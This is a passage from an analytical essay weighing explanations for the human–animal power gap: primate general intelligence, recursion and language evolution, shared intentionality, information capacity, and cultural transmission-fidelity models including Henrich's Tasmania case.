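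This does not flatly contradict Reader's 65%. Amici and colleagues analysed individual scores, which vary because an animal is tired, distracted or lucky. Averaging by species removes most of that noise, so the same general factor explains a larger share of the remaining variation. Averages also hide individual differences, and combining results from different laboratories can make a difference in method look like a difference between species.

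Some psychologists doubt that the differences between species are differences in intelligence. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, argue that non-human vertebrates have the same kinds of cognitive ability, and that apparent exceptions come from tasks poorly suited to some species. But unsuitable tasks would not easily explain why there are also more reports of innovation and tool use in species that do well in the laboratory.

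### Do individuals of one species differ in g?

The clearest positive result in a non-human primate comes from a small study in which Banerjee and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. All the tasks had positive loadings on a general factor, from 0.25 to 0.54. The factor explained about 13% of the variation (the average of the squared loadings), far less than in human tests. Scores on the factor correctly predicted which of two tamarins would do better on a task 64.5% of the time, compared with Deaner's 85% for genera. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that, if the tests were equally accurate, individual tamarins differ less in general ability than primate genera do.

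The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. Amici and colleagues describe an analysis of the Primate Cognition Test Battery in which no single factor could explain the differences among individual chimpanzees. But in 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues reported that chimpanzees' general scores on a version of the battery were partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences accounted for some of the variation. Results for single tasks are less consistent. *Genetic Influences on Receptive Joint Attention in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reports a heritability of about 0.25 among 232 chimpanzees tested on whether they followed a person's attention. The estimate fell to 0.23, just short of statistical significance, after adjusting for age, sex, colony and one gene variant. *Neuroanatomical correlates of individual differences in the object choice task in chimpanzees* reports no significant heritability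 for a related task. Heritable general scores would not show that a single mechanism underlies them, because many genes with separate effects could produce them.

Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, tested 185 children and 55 chimpanzees on nine tasks that required them to hold information in mind, resist an impulse or switch attention. Most correlations between tasks were positive in the children but not in the chimpanzees. This difference may reflect the children's ages rather than a g that only humans have, because the children were between three and six years old and the older ones may have done better on most tasks.

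In a further analysis, Völter and colleagues dropped tasks whose scores were unsuitable for factor analysis, and the two species looked more alike. Each had one weak factor, which explained 16% of the variation in children and 19% in chimpanzees. But chimpanzees' scores on the impulse-control tests did not correlate with their scores on the other tests, so their factor was hardly general. Völter and colleagues included only 95 children and 48 chimpanzees in this analysis, and they cite advice that even correlations need about 250 participants to be stable.

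Unreliable tests can also hide a relationship between abilities. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means that the test has no measurement error. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, measured reliability by testing 43 great apes 28 times over about a year and a half. Four of the five main tasks were reliable, most of them at around 0.75 or more, but choosing the larger amount of food scored only 0.47. If abilities on two such tasks had a true correlation of 0.6, a single round of testing would show only about 0.36.

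Bohn and colleagues found that more than 75% of the reliable differences between the apes were stable over time. After allowing for measurement error, several abilities were correlated, although following a person's gaze was mostly unrelated to the others. This is better evidence for shared abilities than most one-off tests provide. But the sample mixed chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, and it was too small to separate differences between species from differences between individuals. Some apes may also have done consistently better because they were more attentive or eager for food.

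The choice of tests matters too. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, gave nine tasks to 31 pheasants and found no significant general factor. They then tried all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 of the sets produced one. Experimenters who happened to choose one of those 14 sets could have reported that pheasants have general intelligence. A 2020 meta-analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues avoids some of this problem by looking directly at correlations between tasks. The 555 correlations it drew from animal studies averaged only about 0.19. By the formula above, ten tests with that average correlation would have a first factor that explains 27% of the variation, but it would explain 10% even if the tests were unrelated.

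### Why g need not be one mechanism

Separate abilities can produce a general factor if each test uses many of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about human tests in 1916. If ten equally important abilities vary independently, and each test uses six of them chosen at random, two tests will share 3.6 abilities on average and their scores will correlate at about 3.6 / 6, or 0.6. This equals the average correlation in Reader's table, although the example includes no general ability.

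Evolution can create a similar pattern across species. Amici and colleagues point out that group living might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy, so that species good at one tend to be good at the other. Banerjee and colleagues argue that differences in basic properties of nerve tissue could also improve or impair many specialised systems together. More neurons might do this, but would not add a new way of thinking.

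A more basic difficulty is that g describes differences within a group, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains. It does not measure how many kinds of problem an individual can solve. A thousand identical people could all learn chemistry and law, yet g would be undefined because their scores would not vary. Simple animals that differed only in how hungry they were might show a strong g on tests with food rewards. A general factor is therefore not direct evidence of a core of general intelligence, which is supposed to explain the range of problems one mind can solve.

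### Would the same dimension reach humans?

Reader and colleagues left humans out, so their factor describes which abilities go together in other primates. They acknowledge that the pattern might change in a species with language. Apes averaged 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, but the scores have no natural zero, so we can't use them to say how many times as intelligent as monkeys apes are. That means we can't use them to calculate an elasticity either.

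If humans simply had more of the same general intelligence as other primates, they should lead on every kind of task that depends on it. The toddlers Herrmann and colleagues tested did not lead on physical problems overall. Adults' scores would be harder to interpret because they would also reflect schooling and language.

Comparisons between species support a broad dimension of ability linked to brain size, as explanation A predicts. They give little support to explanation B, that one new mental capacity created the power gap, because the dimension already exists in monkeys. High scores seem to have evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes, so they probably did not require a rare evolutionary change. MacLean and colleagues also estimated the abilities of extinct ancestors and found gradual improvement on the way to apes, though such estimates often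 assume gradual change. A new capacity could still have appeared later in humans, and data from other primates could not reveal it.

These results do not show steep returns either. Great apes score highest among non-human primates, but all of them are endangered, while several lower-scoring macaque species are far more numerous. Large bodies and slow breeding explain much of this, but the apes' greater general ability has not been enough to offset them.

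Social learning has a loading of 0.82 on Reader's published factor, almost as high as that of tool use. Species that invent more also copy more, so a general improvement in the brain could have made early humans better both at solving problems alone and at learning solutions from others. This makes it hard to use comparisons of living primates to separate explanation A from explanation C, in which accumulated culture produced the gap.

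## Did language, shared intentionality or recursion create the gap?

Explanation B attributes the power gap to an ability that only humans have, which comparisons among monkeys and apes cannot detect. Its best-developed versions concern recursion, language and shared intentionality, the capacity and motive to share goals and attention with others and act as a joint "we". Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) reject all of them in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, arguing that human minds process more information and have no special ability of this kind.

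An ability can bring a sudden gain either because it is all-or-nothing, so that no animal could have half of it, or because it grows gradually until its benefit jumps. For example, a swimmer whose range increases by ten metres a week gains little for months, until one week she can reach an island a kilometre away. Ordinary improvements to an ape's brain could have produced the human ability if it was gradual, but might never have done so if it was all-or-nothing.

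### Recursion and the single mutation

Recursion means putting a structure inside another of the same kind. "It is raining" fits inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", which fits inside "John doubts that Mary thinks that it is raining", and so on without limit. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, proposed that recursion may be the only part of language unique to humans, and that other animals share the rest to some degree. Chinchillas hear sharp boundaries between speech sounds much as people do, and several other mammals have the lowered larynx that once looked like a special adaptation for speech.

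The case for treating recursion as an all-or-nothing ability is that it puts no limit on sentence length. Raising a system's limit from five words to ten brings it no closer to having no limit. Hauser and colleagues therefore doubted that minor changes to the shared abilities could have produced human language. They suggested that recursion may first have evolved for something else, such as navigation or number.

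In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) reduce recursion to an operation called Merge, which joins two items into a set. Merging "the" with "book" gives {the, book}, and merging that with "bought" gives {bought, {the, book}}. They see no simpler version of this operation, so they argue that it appeared in a single step, although they accept that language as a whole took many. Supporters usually date this step to between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, according to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014) argue that Merge explains why language is so recent and has stayed so stable.

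Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that an operation can be simple to define and still require many evolutionary changes in the brain before anyone can apply it. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* adds that "Merge" combines several properties that could have evolved separately: it joins exactly two items, can reuse its own output, and can move a word from one place in a sentence to another.

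Berwick and Chomsky had also argued that the period was too short for more than one important mutation. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested this argument mathematically. Suppose that carriers of a mutation have 1 + s times as many offspring as other people. In a population of thousands, the probability that the mutation spreads from one carrier to everyone is about

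1 − e^(−2s / (2 + s))

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring (s = 1) has a 49% chance of spreading once it exists, compared with 1% for a mutation that increases the number by 1% (s = 0.01). But mutations with huge benefits arise much more rarely than slightly helpful ones, and many slightly helpful ones can spread at the same time. After allowing for both facts, de Boer and colleagues found that the most likely history was a medium number of mutations with medium effects.

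The calculation removes the argument that there was too little time for Merge to evolve gradually, but it cannot show that half of Merge would have been useful, which Berwick and Chomsky deny.

### Nested sequences in monkeys and crows

If recursion is all-or-nothing and only humans have it, no amount of training should produce it in another animal. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, using pairs of brackets on a touchscreen. Participants learned to touch four brackets in the nested order A B b a, then A C c a, where each capital letter is an opening bracket and its lowercase letter is the matching closing bracket. In the test, they saw the two inner pairs, B b and C c, together for the first time and were rewarded for any order.

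A participant who understood nesting would touch B C c b. One who had learned only that B and C come early and that b and c come late would be as likely to produce the crossed order, B C b c, as the nested one. A participant touching at random would produce a nested order 8% of the time, because 2 of the 24 possible orders are nested.

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, repeated the test with two carrion crows.

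| Group | Participants | Nested orders | Crossed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 10 | 93% | under 5% |
| Tsimane' adults | 37 | 63% | 22% |
| US preschool children | 50 | 43% | 17% |
| Crows | 2 | 38% | 18% |
| Rhesus monkeys, first test | 3 | 26% | 28% |
| Rhesus monkeys, after more training | 3 | 25% | 10% |

The participant counts for the 2020 study come from Science News' *Monkeys may share a key grammar-related skill with humans*. The Tsimane' are an indigenous people of Bolivia, and those in the study had no schooling in reading or mathematics.

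At first the monkeys made as many crossed sequences as nested ones, so they had probably learned only rough positions. After training on two more lists, two monkeys clearly preferred nested orders to crossed ones, while the third usually finished one pair before starting the next. As a group, the monkeys made fewer crossed sequences after the extra training but did not make more nested ones. With brackets they had never seen, only one monkey, Beyoncé, reliably chose nesting. Of her 50 sequences that were either nested or crossed, 34 were nested.

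The crows did about as well as the children without any extra lists. They then learned sequences of three pairs and produced nested orders on 43% of new combinations. Random pecking would do so less than 1% of the time (6 of 720 orders).

But an animal could pass these tests without understanding nesting. The closing brackets had a border around them, so a crow could learn to leave bordered symbols until last. Lind and Jon-And (2025) explain in *Sequences and animal intelligence* that after pecking B and C, the crow would peck c, because c had always followed C in training. Only b would then be left, so the bird would complete a correctly nested sequence by habit. According to Scientific American, the psychologist Arnaud Rey raised this objection to the crow study, and the monkey experiment used the same borders.

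Three pairs make this trick less reliable, because two brackets remain after the first closing one. Liao and colleagues put most weight on lists that combined pairs from the same position in different training lists, so remembered positions gave conflicting guidance. The crows nested 31% of these, far above the 1% expected by chance, but a bird that uses the borders would also beat chance. If it pecked all three opening brackets first and then the closing ones at random, it would nest one time in six. If it also closed the latest pair first, perhaps by matching colours, it would nest half the time. The crows' 31% lies between these figures, so it does not establish that they grasped nesting.

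A stricter test would train an animal on two pairs and see whether it could extend the pattern to three by itself. Liao and colleagues did not try this, partly because even children struggle to generalise to deeper nesting. Chomsky told the Wall Street Journal that neither study convinced him, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The human results fit an all-or-nothing ability less well than the animal results do. Success ranged from 43% in children to 93% in US adults, with unschooled adults in between, and children with better working memory made more nested sequences. People also quickly lose track of nested sentences. Few listeners could say who bit whom in "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran," even though the sentence is grammatical.

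Hauser and colleagues reply that the rule has no limit and that memory restricts how far people can apply it, just as the rules of addition cover numbers too long for anyone to add. This is coherent, but natural selection could act only on what people did with the rule, and that comes in degrees. *The language faculty that wasn't* argues that people learn recursive sentences one construction at a time, using a general ability to learn sequences. The evidence therefore favours recursion as a gradual ability, at least in the form people actually use, but it cannot exclude a sudden change in some underlying rule.

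If Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) are right that recursion also occurs in visual cognition, recursion alone cannot explain why people have language.

### What language adds

Words alone make a large difference. Hauser and colleagues report that an average high school graduate knows up to 60,000 words, whereas a chimpanzee can learn several hundred hand signs with persistent training. A word can also make a complicated idea easier to hold in mind. Someone who knows the word "aunt" does not have to think of a parent's sister each time. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a similar benefit in chimpanzees. Those that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" were better than others at seeing that two relations matched, so the tokens improved their reasoning without changing the brains they were born with.

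A speaker who knows 100 words can form 100 one-word messages, up to 10,000 two-word messages and up to a million three-word messages. Most of these combinations would be nonsense, but allowing one more word per message can still greatly increase the number of things a speaker can say, even in a language without recursion.

Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a study of a child and a bonobo, both about two years old, who had similar training in a keyboard language. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15.

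Language also saves learners a lot of searching. According to Lind and Jon-And, an animal with ten possible actions would need about 1,000 attempts to find one rewarding sequence of three actions by trial and error, and about 10 billion to find a sequence of ten. They note that wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to learn to combine the five basic actions of cracking a nut. A speaker can pass on a ten-step procedure in ten short instructions. With language, people can also plan around things that are out of sight and agree today who will do what tomorrow.

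Most of these benefits need a listener, so the first person with a better ability to speak would have gained little from it. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation is far less likely to spread if its advantage depends on how many others have it. Chomsky avoids this problem by holding that language first helped people think. If language mainly helped them communicate, its benefits could have risen sharply once enough members of a group had it, even though each person's ability had improved only a little.

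### Do apes combine calls?

Two studies from 2025 found more structure in the calls of wild apes than most linguists expected. In one, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed 700 recordings of bonobos and noted more than 300 features of the situations in which the animals called. They treated calls from similar situations as similar in meaning, so they could compare the meaning of a pair of calls with the meanings of its parts. In four types of pair, the meaning of the whole was related to the meanings of both calls. In three of these, one call seemed to modify the other, as in the English phrase "terrible cook", which means someone who cooks badly, not a terrible person who also cooks.

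Cédric Girard-Buttoz, Catherine Crockford and colleagues studied 53 chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast and found 16 two-call combinations. Some seemed to keep the meanings of both calls, some narrowed the meaning of one, and others occurred in situations that neither call alone would predict.

As in syntax, these combinations join meaningful units into a larger unit whose meaning often depends on its parts. But neither study found an ape putting one combination inside another, or anything like nouns and verbs. The stock of calls is also small and mostly innate. Both teams inferred meanings from the context in which apes called, which is weaker evidence than showing that listeners respond to a combination differently from its parts. A defender of Merge can say that pairs that never become parts of larger structures lack what Merge provides. Someone who thinks syntax evolved gradually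 can reply that it would naturally have started with two-unit combinations.

Other parts of language also have separate histories. Apes can barely imitate sounds, whereas parrots and songbirds are very good at it. Human ancestors must therefore have acquired vocal imitation after they split from chimpanzees, and Merge would not have supplied it. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) point out that if language has many features of its own, natural selection probably shaped it. A single lucky mutation would be a better explanation if language were only a minor extension of older abilities.

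Boeckx (2023), in *What made us “hunter-gatherers of words”*, finds that the mutations and behaviours that distinguish *Homo sapiens* appeared piecemeal over a long period, with no sign of one great leap in ancient genomes or archaeology. The failure to find a recent selective sweep at FOXP2 fits this picture. If Neanderthals could speak, some of the steps would have happened earlier.

Language could have evolved gradually even though no living ape has a partial form of it. Hauser and colleagues themselves noted that a gap between living species can evolve gradually, since the species in between may all be extinct. Language looks like a collection of abilities that improved by degrees, with a combined benefit that rose steeply as they came together.

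### Shared intentionality

To learn a word, a child must work out what the speaker is talking about. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues argued in 2005 that humans can do this because they share attention and goals in a way that apes do not. Two chimpanzees may look at the same bird and each know that the other sees it, whereas in joint attention two people look at the bird together and both know they are doing so. Children begin to point things out to others around their first birthday, often just to share their interest.

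When two people carry a table together, they share a goal. Each understands both roles and expects the other to see the job through. Tomasello thinks that this capacity for shared intentionality made language, teaching and social rules possible. It could be all-or-nothing, because two people who each see a bird separately have not partly shared the experience.

The best-known comparison is a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello. Children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees did tasks and played games with an adult, who suddenly stopped taking part. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again, but no chimpanzee did. The chimpanzees could coordinate with the adult to get food but were not interested in games that had no reward beyond playing together.

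In 2011, Katharina Hamann, Warneken, Tomasello and a colleague reported that three-year-olds shared rewards more equally if they had worked together for them than if the rewards had simply appeared. Working together had no such effect on chimpanzees.

These results fit the large lead on social tasks that Herrmann and colleagues found in two-and-a-half-year-old children, and they have similar weaknesses. The sample was only three chimpanzees, their partner belonged to another species, and an ape may not care about a human game even if it understands what a shared game is.

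Apes look more cooperative when they are with other apes. In 2016 Malini Suchak, Frans de Waal and colleagues gave a group of eleven chimpanzees an apparatus that released food only when two or three of them worked it together. The chimpanzees chose their own partners, cooperated thousands of times, and found ways to deter those who tried to steal the food. Raphaela Heesen and colleagues reported in 2021 that bonobos and chimpanzees usually exchanged looks or signals before they started playing or grooming together and again before they stopped. This resembles how people greet each other and say goodbye, which some philosophers treat as a sign of joint commitment.

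In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye tested whether bonobos would show a partner where a treat was hidden when the partner didn't know. A bonobo watched someone hide the treat under one of three cups. Its human partner either saw this too or had a blocked view, and then looked for the treat to give to the bonobo. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when the partner had not seen the treat being hidden.

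This is good evidence that a bonobo can keep track of what a partner knows and act on it. However, Townrow and Krupenye tested only three males, including Kanzi, all of whom had long experience with people. The bonobos also got the treat, so they had a selfish reason to point, whereas a one-year-old who points at a passing aeroplane does it only to share the sight with someone.

The ape evidence therefore undermines the claim that only humans can coordinate around a common goal or notice a partner's ignorance. It is weaker evidence against the claim that only humans regularly want to share attention for its own sake. It is still unclear whether that motive is new or a stronger version of an old one, though I expect evolution to change a motive's strength more easily than it creates a new motive. Even a modest increase could have a large effect, because a child who enjoys attending to things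 with adults does so all day and learns each time.

### More capacity without a special ingredient

Cantlon and Piantadosi doubt that a social motive can explain much. They argue that it would mainly give a child more opportunities to learn, and that apes raised with plenty of human attention still do not learn as children do. They also criticise "silver bullet" theories based on recursion or language. Each might explain one human skill, but not why humans also learn simple rules faster, remember more and control their impulses better. They attribute all of these differences to information capacity, the amount of information that a mind can store and pass between its systems in a given time.

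Their account explains how a gradual increase in memory capacity could produce new kinds of thinking. A learner who can hold only three items in mind will never notice that AB repeats in ABAB, because three items are too few to contain AB twice. With room for a fourth item, the repetition becomes visible. They checked this with a computer model that searched for the shortest rule that could generate a sequence. For very short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise it. Useful rules began to appear once the model could handle more than four or five items. Analogies and nested sentences also involve at least four items, which might be why apes find both difficult.

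Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to become 90% accurate at picking the odd one out of three objects, while children aged three to five needed 203. A special instinct for language or social life would not obviously help with this task, though the children's experience of words and games might. The bonobo in the keyboard study could tell a request to put water in cola from a request to put cola in water, so it understood something about word order. It had more trouble when a request named two foods to hand over, which required it to remember more but not to understand a new principle.

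But the four-item limit does not separate humans from apes cleanly. Ayumu remembered the order of five numerals, and some zoo chimpanzees kept track of four or more boxes. Baboons can repeat sequences of four locations more often than chance would predict. If four places in memory were enough for grammar and analogy, these animals should do better at both. Cantlon and Piantadosi can answer that capacity varies with the task, and they acknowledge that it is hard to measure. But without an independent measure, they could explain almost any failure by saying that the task demanded too much.

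The timing of children's development also fits poorly with the capacity explanation. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can do until the child is about three, when growing capacity allows more abstract thought. But the children in Warneken's experiment were under two, and Herrmann's two-and-a-half-year-olds were already far ahead of chimpanzees in social learning while only matching them on physical problems. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that social learning demands more capacity because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. This might account for copying a demonstration, but it does not explain why the toddlers in Warneken's experiment tried to restart a game.

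They attribute the extra capacity to a denser cortex, but the available counts imply that the human cortex is less dense than the chimpanzee's, with about 14 million neurons per gram compared with at least 19 million. However, the chimpanzee count comes from one animal, and the theory might work just as well if the extra capacity came from a larger total number of neurons or connections.

Lind and Jon-And raise the deeper objection that animals may have a different kind of memory, not just less of it. On their view, an animal remembers recent events as fading traces, with no exact record of their order. In one experiment, zebra finches learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to sequences such as BBA. When they later heard ABBA, which begins and ends with the same sound, most ignored it. A bird that had learned that the first and last sounds must match should have responded, but one guided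 by its most recent memories would treat ABBA like BBA. Strengthening these memory traces would not necessarily produce a memory for order. If Lind and Jon-And are right, exact memory for sequences is a candidate for the new capacity in explanation B.

The capacity account is still the clearest example of an ability that grows gradually while its benefits rise sharply, and it shows that a difference in kind between two species need not come from a new mental faculty. It gives some support to explanation A, since one general improvement could help with many tasks at once. Greater capacity can explain why children learn so much, but not how earlier generations came to have so much to teach them. A child with enough memory for a grammar still has to learn it from people who speak the language. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that children have to learn most distinctively human skills, and they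 present their theory as compatible with accounts based on culture.

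## Can slightly more accurate copying start lasting cultural growth?

Children can build on earlier generations' knowledge only if enough of it was kept and passed on. Many animals learn from one another, but most of their traditions stay simple. One proposed reason is that their transmission fidelity is too low, meaning that learners too rarely acquire a skill accurately enough to pass it on. If lasting cultural growth starts only above some level of fidelity, a modest improvement in copying could have started it. That would make explanation C, in which the power gap comes from accumulated culture, more plausible, because a small change in the brain would be enough to start the accumulation.

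### Three simple calculations

The numbers in these calculations are illustrations, not estimates for any real species.

Suppose someone invents a skill, and in each generation one learner tries to copy it and succeeds with probability p. The skill lasts 1 / (1 − p) generations on average, counting the inventor's. This is 10 generations at p = 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error rate and so doubles the skill's expected life. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo uses the same step to suggest that culture could become much more useful quite abruptly as a species makes fewer errors. On its own, though, this calculation contains no threshold. The expected life rises smoothly with p, and the skill eventually dies out unless copying is perfect.

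A threshold appears if two learners watch each person who has the skill. Each holder then produces 2p new holders on average. At p = 0.5 or below, that is one or fewer, and the skill is certain to die out. Above 0.5 it has some chance, s, of lasting indefinitely. Each learner starts a lasting line with probability p × s, and the skill dies out only if neither does, so

s = 1 − (1 − ps)²

Above the threshold, the solution is s = (2p − 1) / p². The chance of survival is about 0.33 at p = 0.55 and 0.56 at p = 0.60. A skill that is certain to die out at p = 0.50 will therefore probably last at p = 0.60.

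The third calculation follows a group's whole stock of skills, x. In each generation the group invents v skills from scratch and builds b new ones on each skill it already has. It also loses a share 1 − p of the stock:

change in x per generation = v + bx − (1 − p)x

If b = 0.07 and p = 0.90, the group loses 10% of its skills each generation and adds only 7% by building on existing ones, so the stock levels off at about 33v. If p rises to 0.95, the group loses 5% and still adds 7%, so the stock grows by 2% a generation, plus the new inventions. The change from levelling off to lasting growth comes at p = 0.93, where p + b = 1.

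| Fidelity (p) | Average life of a skill, in generations | Stock after 100 generations | Stock after 400 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 32v | 33v |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 63v | 98v |
| 0.93 | 14.3 | 100v | 400v |
| 0.94 | 16.7 | 170v | 5,300v |
| 0.95 | 20 | 312v | 138,000v |

The group in each row starts with no skills, and 400 generations is about 10,000 years. From the top row to the bottom, the average life of a skill doubles, while the stock of skills after 400 generations rises about 4,000-fold. The elasticity of the stock with respect to fidelity is about 42 after 100 generations and 154 after 400, and it keeps rising for as long as one group's stock grows and the other's does not.

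These returns have a limit. Since p cannot exceed 1, better copying cannot raise growth above 7% a generation in this example. Faster growth would require a higher b, the rate at which people build on what they know.

The word "fidelity" is also ambiguous. In the equation, p is the chance that the group as a whole keeps a skill, which can be much higher than the accuracy of any one learner. If ten people each have a 50% chance of learning a skill, the chance that all of them fail is only 0.1%, so a group can preserve knowledge reliably even when its members copy poorly.

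### From illustrations to published models

In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) modeled this effect by giving each learner n "cultural parents", chosen at random from the previous generation. In a large population, a skill can persist only if the copying fidelity p multiplied by n is greater than 1. With two cultural parents, the threshold is again 0.5, and the shares of the population that end up with the skill are the same 33% and 56% as in the second calculation. With ten, a fidelity of 0.23 is enough for 90% of the population to have the skill.

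A tradition cannot last if each learner has only one cultural parent, unless the skill also comes from another source, such as individual discovery. Even at p = 0.9, keeping a skill in 90% of the population would require 47% of those who failed to copy it to discover it alone. Field researchers often describe infant chimpanzees learning to crack nuts from their mothers. If Enquist and colleagues are right, the mother can hardly be the only source of a difficult skill. In their simulations of small populations, a slight increase in fidelity turned short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones. They suggested this threshold effect might help explain why humans have so much more culture than other animals.

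A skill can last without the culture growing. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, concluded that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth, however accurate it is. Existing culture must also make people more creative. In the third calculation, too, the stock levels off at 100v without b, even with a fidelity of 0.99.

The best-known test of the fidelity argument is a simulation in Lewis and Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012). A group starts with two of ten possible simple traits and goes through 5,000 events. At each event, it acquires another simple trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. Less useful traits tend to disappear first. Lewis and Laland varied how often each kind of event happened, with a lower loss rate representing more accurate copying.

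When losses made up more than half of all events, the group sometimes had no culture left. At exactly half, some culture could accumulate, and the number and complexity of traits rose sharply when the loss rate fell to 0.4. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for the rate of combination. The rate of inventing simple traits had no significant effect.

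The position of this threshold largely follows from the model's design. Every event either adds a trait or removes one, so a group will usually gain traits if fewer than half of the events are losses. Lowering the loss rate also made creative events more frequent, which could have produced the same result, so Lewis and Laland varied all the rates independently. The loss rate was still the most important. But even at a loss rate of 0.4, growth depended on the kind of creativity. The number of traits levelled off below 80 when groups relied mostly on new inventions, and grew exponentially into the hundreds when they did more combining and modifying.

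Other models give different thresholds. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulates brain size and social learning evolving together. If most individuals already learn from others at the start, large brains and social learning evolve under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeds 0.85. The threshold rises to nearly 1 under the more plausible assumption that most individuals begin by learning alone. The existence of a threshold is therefore fairly robust, but its value depends on the model and its starting conditions.

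Growth may also stop because people have to learn what their predecessors knew before they can improve on it, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. None of these thresholds accounts for that. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* adds this constraint to a model of steady growth, and the growth stops. The model in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* has a similar ceiling, set partly by how much time people have and how efficiently they learn. To keep growing, a society would need to get round the limit on what one person can learn in a lifetime, for example by having people specialise.

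### Population size and Tasmania

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the number of people who learn from one another matters as much as how well they copy. In the model by Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but the results vary, and β measures how much. Occasionally a lucky mistake or experiment makes someone better than the expert. The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

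−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

A larger group is more likely to produce someone exceptional, whom everyone then copies. Skill rises if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577) and falls if it is smaller. Reducing α from eight times β to seven times β lowers this critical number from about 1,670 to about 620, so a modest improvement in accuracy can make up for a large reduction in population. Variation in mistakes also helps, because a group that copied perfectly would never improve.

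Henrich applied this to Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

Some of this difference seems to reflect losses. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but at one site the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3:1 about 7,000 years ago to 15:1 some 3,000 years later. By about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared, and fish bones vanished from the archaeological record at around the same time. Stone tools, which are easier to learn to make, improved slightly. This fits the model, in which a smaller population can keep simple skills while losing difficult ones. A group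 with 4,000 learners can maintain skills with an α up to about 8.9 times β, but the limit falls to about 7.3 times β with 800 learners, Henrich's estimate for Tasmania at European contact.

Henrich's comparison of Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, weakens the alternative explanation that Tasmanians gave up tools because their climate made them unnecessary. The Fuegians hunted seals and birds in a similar or colder climate, but they had bows, fishing spears, nets and sewn clothing, and one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north. Climate is therefore a weak explanation for the whole pattern, although the comparison cannot show why any particular tool disappeared. Fishing is an especially uncertain example, because the fish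 bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Their main objection is that people in small societies do not all copy the best expert. Many learn mainly from a parent, and some later refine their skills by watching others. In simulations where everyone copies only a parent, or copies whatever most people do, larger populations are no more skilled. When people copy at random, population size matters only within a certain range. Henrich had shown that the threshold stays the same if people learn from parents only part of the time, but some of his learners still copy the best expert. The dispute is therefore about how much people in ancient societies copied the best expert, which is hard to find out.

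Vaesen and colleagues also question whether lower skill leads to simpler tools. A shrinking group that becomes worse at net fishing might practise more, trade for food or accept a smaller catch, since it has fewer people to feed. They also argue that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the model's predictions. Defenders of the model replied that the critics had overlooked findings that link larger populations to higher rates of innovation.

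Even if the Tasmanian losses are real, they are a single case in which isolation coincided with a changing climate and the loss of half the land. Bone tools also survived for more than 6,000 years after the separation. The model allows for slow decline, but without measurements of α and β it cannot predict how slow. An explanation of losses also need not explain gains. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* points out that assuming that learners choose experts perfectly is cautious when a model predicts decline, but makes the model likely to overestimate the benefits of population growth.

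Tasmania is still relevant to the power gap because, if the losses happened, people with the same mental abilities had less technology as a result of belonging to a smaller network.

### Do other apes fall below the threshold?

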